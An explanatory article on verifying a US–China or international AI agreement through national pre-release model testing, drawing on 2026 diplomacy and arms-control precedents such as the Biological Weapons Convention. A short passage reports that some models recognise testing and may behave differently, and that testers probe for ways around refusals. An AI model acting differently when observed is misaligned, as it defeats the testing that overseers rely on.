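# Verifying compliance with an AI agreement through national pre-release testing

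## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement by national testing?

National pre-release testing is one possible way to check compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Each government tests its own companies' most capable AI models before their public release, then tells the other governments what it did and what it found. No foreign inspectors enter laboratories or data centres, so the other governments judge compliance from these reports and from whatever they can find out themselves.

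As of early December 2026, no AI agreement is verified by national testing. The closest is a dialogue that the United States and China opened in September 2026, in which Washington expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, warned in *Verification of Frontier AI* that states may resist verification as a threat to the security of their systems or as meddling in their domestic affairs. Testing at home, without inspectors, avoids most of that resistance but provides less evidence of compliance.

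### Models, weights and tests

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A comparatively short program uses them to turn an input, such as a question, a picture or the contents of a computer screen, into an output. The developer's computers adjust the weights little by little during training, as the model processes vast quantities of text and other data. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, which they cannot then take back. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

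A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability then available. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses much the same definition, comparing models with the most advanced ones today. A model that counts as frontier when two governments sign an agreement may be ordinary a year later, so the governments would have to keep deciding which models the agreement covers.

An examiner with the weights of such a model could learn little by reading them. The board considers current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party, and notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Testers therefore study the model's behaviour. They give it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or correcting errors in a laboratory procedure, and score the results. They also test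 the safeguards by asking for something harmful and, if the model refuses, looking for a way round the refusal.

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out all that a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes further training. A low score from a careless test looks the same on paper as a low score from a thorough one. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do. A result holds only for the version tested, with the tools the testers gave it. Pre-release testing can also miss internal use, because a developer or a government agency may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, or without ever releasing it.

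### A ladder of evidence

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In arms control, verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping its commitments. That judgment is partly political, since the same evidence may satisfy one government and alarm another. According to the board, the purposes of verification include detecting and deterring violations and giving honest parties a way to show that they comply.

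Evidence about compliance can be ranked by how much it depends on the good faith of the state being checked. The most dependent is the national declaration, a state's own statement about its activities, holdings or compliance. Next are confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notices, exchanges of information and visits by delegations. They give the other side something to ask questions about and make an innocent event less likely to look like an attack, but they do not show whether the state is complying. National technical means depend less on good faith. They are instruments a state uses to observe another from outside, such as satellites that photograph missile bases and seismometers that detect underground explosions. The least dependent are inspections, in which the other party or an international body gets access to sites, records or systems inside the country.

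The biggest step is from confidence-building measures to national technical means, because from that rung on the observing state no longer has to take anyone's word. It is also the step that AI makes hardest. Large-scale AI development needs big clusters of computers, which the board considers easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house these clusters, but the photographs don't show what the models inside can do.

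For the government that runs it, a national test is a measurement made with direct access to the model, which would place it near the top of the ladder. A rival government sees neither the model nor the test. It receives only a report, and a state's report about its own models is a declaration, even when extensive laboratory work supports it.

Suppose government A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that government B is hiding a model above some agreed limit. B then reports that all its models tested below the limit. If B is complying, it will certainly send that report. If a cheating B would certainly send it too, the report contains no information, and A's estimate should stay at 20 percent. But if a cheating B had a 50 percent chance of being deterred from lying, because a defector or an intercepted message might expose it, A's estimate should fall to about 11 percent (0.2 × 0.5, divided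 by the sum of 0.2 × 0.5 and 0.8). The estimate falls because lying is risky for B, and the quality of B's test does not enter the calculation.

Test quality does matter when the worry is honest error. A government that wants to comply may not know that one of its companies has built a model over the limit, and a good test will reveal it. For some dangers that both governments want to prevent, such as a model that helps terrorists, good testing may be most of what they need from each other.

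The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require AI developers to report on what their systems can do, but that this self-reporting does not replace external oversight. A government that tests its own companies' models provides some of that oversight domestically. A rival government, however, would see the company and the government testing it as being on the same side.

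One reason to settle for the lowest level of verification is that the higher levels are not ready. The board discusses hardware that could prove certain facts about a training run without revealing the rest. It reports that expert estimates of what it would take to put this into practice between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The board expects that an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting.

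### The US–China understandings of 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China had a short history before 2026. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new dialogue, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found the gap of more than two years that followed remarkable, given how fast the technology was developing and the growing number of incidents.

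President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 reopened the subject. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he spoke in general terms about promoting the technology's development and improving its governance.

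The dialogue began four months later, as part of the trade talks that the two countries' economic teams held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported a statement from China's commerce ministry, which named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the heads of the dialogue and said that they had already held its first session. In Geneva, by contrast, security and foreign policy officials had led the delegations. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

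Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The visit produced the only texts on AI that both governments have published in nearly matching form. The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither mentions testing, limits or verification.

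The American and Chinese texts differ slightly in wording. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also said that the two sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. If the two governments cannot settle on one name for the technology in a three-sentence text, they will need some time to agree on a definition of a dangerous capability.

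Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was equally unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would tell the other. China's written list of outcomes, as reported in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the dialogue and the channel and, separately, a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The leaders' statements also differed. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for development "always under human control", in remarks also reported in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

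The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, in a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks. Bessent stated an expectation, which binds neither side. "Best practices" are methods, such as, perhaps, how testers choose tasks or how long they take. The two governments could exchange these regularly without either learning how any model scored. Bessent did not say that either side would test any particular model, and he told the same audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

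Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

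In Shenzhen, Trump publicly declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which Euronews contrasted with Xi's position in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety and would work on them together. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he announced that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump did not list the guardrails in either of these later remarks, both reported in Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

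Bessent gave the most specific account that day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both versions. Only the first would require a human to take part when a program picks supply routes for an army, because that is a military decision but not the launch of a major operation.

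The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

| Subject | American account | Closest Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written: fact sheet of 25 September | Written: State Council text of 26 September |
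| Channel for incidents | Written: same fact sheet | Written: same text |
| Exchange of pre-release testing practices | Spoken: Bessent's speech of 10 November | The September text on "risks and benefits", with no mention of testing |
| Humans in military decisions | Spoken: Bessent on television, 20 November | Xi's general call for human control, 19 November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken: Trump's press conference, 20 November | The pledge of greater cooperation on AI in the Shenzhen readout |

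Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so his remarks deserve more weight than a passing comment, but they are still one party's account of what the other accepted. Xi's words are consistent with that account but do not confirm it, because "human control" of AI in general may mean much less, or much more, than having a human involved in every decision to launch a major operation.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"). It is unclear whether the delegations met that day. The leaders have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami").

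### Three kinds of commitment

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. They commit the two governments to talk, but neither require nor forbid them to do anything with a model. An exchange of testing practices would be a similar measure. National testing could verify an agreement only if it included a promise about models. There are three kinds of such promises, and what a test can show about compliance differs greatly among them.

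A testing commitment is a promise to follow a procedure, such as having government testers examine every frontier model before it goes on sale. The United States has an order on testing and China has filing rules for models, but these are domestic measures, and neither country is obliged to the other to keep them. Verifying a testing commitment means establishing whether the test took place, on which version of the model, and before what date. Records can show much of this if the other side can see them and has reason to think they are genuine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compliance with safety evaluation protocols among the things parties could verify now or soon. However, because the commitment covers only testing, a government can test a model, find it dangerous, and still let the company release it without breaking the agreement.

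In a threshold commitment, a state promises to keep a model capability below a fixed level, or to allow it only behind safeguards. It might promise that no released model will give a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon, or that only vetted users will get a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Testing can directly measure what the state promised, provided the parties agree on the tasks and the passing mark. A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because other testers or tools might get it to succeed.

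It also matters whether the parties promise to limit a model's capability or to give it safeguards. A capability limit applies to the weights wherever they go, but safeguards depend on who holds the weights, since anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to train its refusals away.

A use commitment concerns what people do with AI, regardless of what it can do. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Bessent described are both examples. The board says verification might include "application-specific verification", which means finding out whether a system is being used in a particular field, such as medicine, finance or the military. A pre-release test contributes very little to this because it takes place before the system is used, and the same weights can summarise patient records in a hospital or rank targets in a command post. Testers can find out whether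 a model is good at ranking targets, but whether an officer has to approve the list depends on orders, software and habits inside the armed forces. Whether an outsider could check any of those is a separate and harder question.

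## How have arms control agreements without inspections fared?

Governments have often limited their weapons without allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered only arms that each could monitor by itself, from outside. An AI agreement that relies on national tests would be harder to monitor, because a model's capabilities can't be photographed. Its closer precedents are agreements that had no inspections even though outsiders could see little. They include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the nuclear withdrawals that American and Soviet leaders announced in 1991, and the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through computer networks.

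### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a useful comparison because its parties could observe nearly everything they needed to check compliance. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed not to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Such explosions are hard to hide. An atmospheric test throws up radioactive dust, which the wind carries across borders. The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 when its aircraft collected some of this dust over the Pacific.

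A well-contained underground test releases no dust. Seismometers record the shock, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that they could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and they left underground tests out of the treaty.

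The three governments kept the promise that remained and never tested above ground again. The treaty allowed underground tests, and together they carried out more than a thousand more. A few of these violated the treaty by leaking radioactive dust across a border, and Washington and Moscow complained to each other but kept the treaty. They argued about the size of the underground explosions until 1988, when they measured tests at each other's sites in a joint experiment.

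### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. Whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, in amounts suited to that purpose, but not to fill a bomb. An observer cannot tell the two activities apart from overhead photographs of a facility, and may not be able to even by walking through it.

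The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and no international organisation to implement it. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the council, could veto any investigation of itself.

Western governments accepted such weak arrangements partly because they thought the weapons were of little use. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, on advice that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The United States therefore gave up nothing by signing. Soviet leaders took a different view, and after signing they expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, with much of it hidden behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

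In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. It had satellite photographs and émigrés' accounts, but no one in the city. The Soviet government later sent doctors abroad to defend its explanation, and some respected American scientists found them credible.

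The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had thought the Soviet account plausible, then led a team to the city to trace where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. His team published the map in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

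By then people from inside the programme had described it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and a second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude that the convention failed to detect the Soviet violation because it lacked verification and relied too much on self-reporting. In 1992, American, British and Russian officials agreed on mutual visits. The visitors saw civilian sites but never the Russian military laboratories, and the visits petered out within a few years.

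#### The annual declarations

Meanwhile, at their second review conference in 1986, with Sverdlovsk still unexplained, the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each April, a state now reports on the previous calendar year. It lists its research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and vaccine factories, along with any past weapons programme. These reports are only confidence-building measures, since nobody is responsible for checking them.

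Until about 2020, fewer than half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed reports in a typical year. Participation has since risen, and a UN background paper, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), puts the record at 113 states, or about 60 percent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 reports had come in for the following round, so the record looked likely to be broken. The Implementation Support Unit, which collects the reports and is the closest thing the convention has to a secretariat, has a staff of four.

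Filing a report is also a low standard. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, a shortage of people to analyse them, and restricted access to many of them. The public can read a state's report only if that state agrees, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs portal *CBM Report Submissions* (2026). CBW Events (2025), which has covered the convention's meetings since 2006, suggests that some states may not file because nobody has made clear what the reports achieve.

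The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 while running its weapons programme, so filing a report was not evidence of compliance.

Even a state that thinks it is complying may leave activities out of its declarations. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. The United States had not declared these projects. American officials considered them defensive and therefore legal, but an analyst in Moscow who learned of the bomblet from a newspaper would have had trouble being sure of that.

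#### The failed protocol and the current talks

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a legally binding protocol, with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations on short notice. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence laboratories. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. Daley gives a broader explanation that includes disputes over biodefence and over export controls, which some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen. The two official objections were hard to meet together, because visits intrusive enough to catch more cheats would also have exposed more secrets.

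No serious negotiation on verification took place for the next two decades. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group whose seven subjects include compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one delegation can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's August 2026 session day by day. Most delegations broadly supported the draft report, but Iran and Russia had objected to parts of it at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification.

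Drafting has gone fairly quickly. The chair counted about half of the text as agreed in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the share had reached 93.5 percent by late August 2026, including passages that delegates had settled only informally. These figures overstate progress, because no delegation is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. On verification, the text proposes a further working group rather than inspections, and delegates have been negotiating over what that group may discuss and whether any arrangements it considers could be binding.

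The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

This evidence alone does not show that the convention failed. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, acknowledges that it lacks institutions and formal verification, but notes that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared and gives the convention much of the credit. Most governments seem not to want these weapons, and the convention confirmed that preference and attached some shame to acquiring them. It did not stop the one government that wanted them badly, and for many years other governments could not use it to establish that this government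 had them.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and include nuclear artillery shells, mines and depth charges. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia.

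These announcements, now called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were parallel promises with no signed agreement. Bush's advisers wanted speed because the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear warheads scattered across its republics, and negotiators would have needed years just to define and count them. Both governments also had reasons to act alone. American nuclear shells in West Germany had lost their purpose when Germany reunited, and the US Navy was glad to be rid of weapons that complicated its port visits. Moscow wanted its warheads back before new and possibly unfriendly states took control of them.

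The promises did not require the two sides to exchange data, so each reported progress when it chose to, in speeches and at international conferences. Neither could see much of what the other was doing. A nuclear artillery shell fits in the back of a truck, looks much like an ordinary shell, and is fired from the same gun. Satellites could pick out depots and rail traffic, but they could not count warheads in a bunker.

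Both countries still withdrew their tactical warheads, and no arms control treaty had moved as many warheads as quickly. Russia had brought its warheads home from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. In July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete, and the United States then dismantled roughly 2,000 shells and short-range missile warheads. Russian officials later claimed to have cut their tactical arsenal by three quarters. Outside estimates of the 1991 Russian arsenal range from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, and the American government more recently estimated it at 1,000 to 2,000, so a very large reduction almost certainly took place.

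Yeltsin had promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for air defence and for aircraft. Observers could not check whether he had kept this promise because Russia never declared how many warheads it had at the start. If analysts in Washington believed that 1,000 warheads for aircraft remained, Russia could have fully complied or committed a serious breach, depending on whether it had 2,000 or 1,200 in 1991.

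In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations, and that Russia had carried out what it had announced. The two sides had no agreed document or commission for settling the dispute. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, did not cover tactical weapons, and a decade later American experts still hoped to bring them into talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

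In 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had moved tactical warheads into Belarus, some thirty years after removing them from the country. Commercial satellite pictures showed new fences and buildings at a depot, but analysts could not tell from the pictures whether there were any warheads inside.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber-espionage

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency, which American officials attributed to Chinese hackers. Such a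 theft would not have broken the pledge, because spies steal personnel files for governments rather than companies.

The two sides set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. They did not promise to report their own hacking, and no government would have. But each had a source of evidence that the parties to the BWC lacked, because the thefts took place on the victim's own computers. Investigators can study the intruder's tools, working hours and network addresses, and the files taken. American security companies had been doing this for years and selling the results.

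Security companies' early findings were encouraging. In June 2016 FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or otherwise working in its interests. The number of networks it saw them break into had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But 13 of the groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge. CrowdStrike had reported intrusions at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement, some starting the day after it.

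The decline in FireEye's figures began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke, so the figures do not show that the pledge caused it. FireEye pointed to several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to moonlight for companies. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 Washington signalled that it was preparing sanctions. On this reading, the change was already under way before the pledge, though the pledge may have helped it last.

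The hackers may also have become better at hiding. A security company can count only the intrusions it finds. Many analysts think the work moved from easily detected military units to more careful teams under China's civilian intelligence service. If it did, some of the fall in the count came from intrusions going undetected.

American officials had concluded by 2018 that the pledge was no longer working. That March, the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement, and in December prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. The United States and its allies made further accusations in 2021. China denied all the accusations. Its spokesmen called them fabricated, said the government had never taken part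 in or supported the theft of trade secrets, and described the United States as the bigger hacker.

The wording of the pledge would have made the dispute hard to settle even between friendly governments. Suppose investigators prove that a Chinese intelligence officer copied the design of an aircraft engine. Stealing it for the air force would be ordinary espionage, but stealing it for a state-owned manufacturer of airliners would violate the pledge. Investigators would therefore have to establish what somebody in China intended to do with the file, which forensic evidence from the victim's computer would not show.

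### Why states refuse inspections that would help them

Governments rarely accept inspections, even though inspections might have prevented these quarrels and an honest state has good reason to show that it is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to prove compliance also exposes other secrets, which the inspecting side may use in a later war or arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

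Their model has two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. A offers B a reward for not arming, such as a better settlement of their disputes, and withdraws it if it catches B cheating. Take first what they call a closed deal, in which A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. In any period a secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding, success is worth G to B compared with being caught, and the attempt costs k. The left side is what B risks. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is the most A can offer as a reward. B loses it if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if it has not yet succeeded and A detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ is slightly below one because a payoff in the next period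 counts for a little less than the same payoff now.

Suppose, for illustration and leaving δ aside, that the surplus is 10, the gain from successful cheating is 50 and the cost of trying is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success per period, B's temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4, and A needs about a 33 percent chance of detecting the programme to outweigh it. If B works faster and the chance of success rises to 20 percent, the temptation rises to 9 and A needs a detection chance of about 88 percent, which is much harder to achieve.

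When A's own means of monitoring fall short, B can admit inspectors, allow overflights or hand over information. But as B reveals more, A learns more about B's weaknesses, and at some point A would do better to exploit them than to honour the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this risk some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up until A was satisfied. With the risk, an agreement is possible only if the minimum transparency that satisfies A is no higher than the maximum that is safe for B. In the second example, if opening up enough to give A a 60 percent chance of detection already made an attack attractive, the two states would have no deal, although both would be better off with one.

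Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods, including the years between the world wars. The naval powers limited battleships without inspections then, because a battleship took years to build and people in any port would talk about it. They could not do the same for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could also make bombers. Inspections would have solved this problem, but Britain refused them for fear of revealing how run-down its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

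Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work and where he also lived. The CIA, which was trying to have him overthrown, had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons work, when he was mostly hiding the arrangements for his own safety.

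Negotiators have sometimes agreed on inspections that limit what each side reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its own factories. The treaty signed in 1987 had narrower inspections, which gave each side less information but which both accepted. They included a sensor at one missile plant that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

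Scholars disagree about how much the trade-off explains. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical questions of monitoring are secondary, because both sides must first be open to a deal. Vaynman has since turned to domestic politics. Her 2026 book argues, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, which fits the autumn of 1991 rather well.

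Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, adds that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Opponents of a test ban used to emphasize the possibility that someone might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern. This was physically possible, but how seriously to take it was a matter of choice. Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself, because fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access than the other side can tolerate. His example is a limit on the computing power used to train AI models, but the Senate debates of the 1960s and 1980s followed much the same pattern.

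### When agreements without inspections have held

The history suggests that an agreement without inspections is more likely to last if the parties would want to do most of what they promise even if the other side did not, if cheating would gain them little, and if each can see enough from outside to notice a significant violation. Coe and Vaynman's closed deal covers the last two conditions, since it needs detection to be good in proportion to the temptation to cheat. The first condition, self-interest, reduces that temptation.

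| Agreement | Self-interest | Gain from cheating | View from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Strong: public fear of fallout, and underground tests still allowed | Low | Good | The parties kept it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Strong for most parties, absent in the Soviet leadership | Low in Washington's view, high in Moscow's | Poor | Most parties seem to have complied; a vast Soviet violation |
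| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Strong in 1991, weaker in Russia later | Low beside the long-range arsenals | Poor | Large withdrawals; a lasting dispute over the rest |
| 2015 cyber pledge | Partial | High for some Chinese industries | Fair for intrusions, poor for their purpose | A fall in detected intrusions, then accusations and denials |

The BWC allows the closest comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union made the same promise under the same rules and neither could inspect the other. The United States, which had already decided against the weapons, gave up its arsenal, while the Soviet Union, which still wanted them, built more. Self-interest is the obvious explanation for the difference. Another is that American journalists, congressional committees and courts made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide in the United States, as the story of 2001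 suggests. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that open societies are easier to monitor from outside. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, so American compliance is little reason to trust a closed government's promise.

In the nuclear case, the promises held as long as both governments wanted to do what they had promised. A few hundred hidden nuclear artillery shells would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of long-range warheads each, so neither had to worry much about being cheated. Then Russia's conventional forces decayed during the 1990s, and its generals came to value their remaining tactical weapons. The dispute over Russia's compliance began at roughly that point. Since the initiatives had no procedure for revising the promises or answering questions about them, the two governments could only contradict each other.

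The cyber pledge was the easiest of the three agreements to monitor from outside, but it did not last either. Its failure suggests that detection is not enough. American investigators found intrusions, named the hackers and published their photographs, but the suspects stayed in China, and the punishments came slowly and became mixed up with a wider trade war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B fears detection only because A will then withdraw the reward. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often fails to do this and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process. If that is right, it weakens every deal of this type. In the first numerical example, a 40 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If A acts on only half of what it detects,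 the effective chance is 20 percent, and B should cheat.

Four agreements are too few to prove a rule, and a government's interests are easier to identify once its behaviour is known. Still, the pattern gives some guidance on which promises about AI could work without inspectors. The United States and China each have reason to keep a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen off the open market, whatever the other does, much as Nixon had reason to give up germ weapons without waiting for Moscow. A promise to hold back a model's ability to break into defended networks would be less likely to hold without inspectors. Both countries' intelligence services want that ability, and Coe and Vaynman use cyber weapons as an example of arms that are harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe later built a wider theory on that difference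 between military and civilian technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Before relying on a promise about hacking ability, a rival would want to know what the other government's testers had measured, and on which models.

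## What do the United States and China test before a model is released?

American government testers mainly check whether a model could help someone break into computers or build a weapon, and developers submit models voluntarily. Chinese regulators must clear a chatbot before a company can open it to the public, and they mainly check whether it will say things that Chinese law forbids. A rival government trying to judge compliance from these tests would learn different things from each country, and both are secretive about results.

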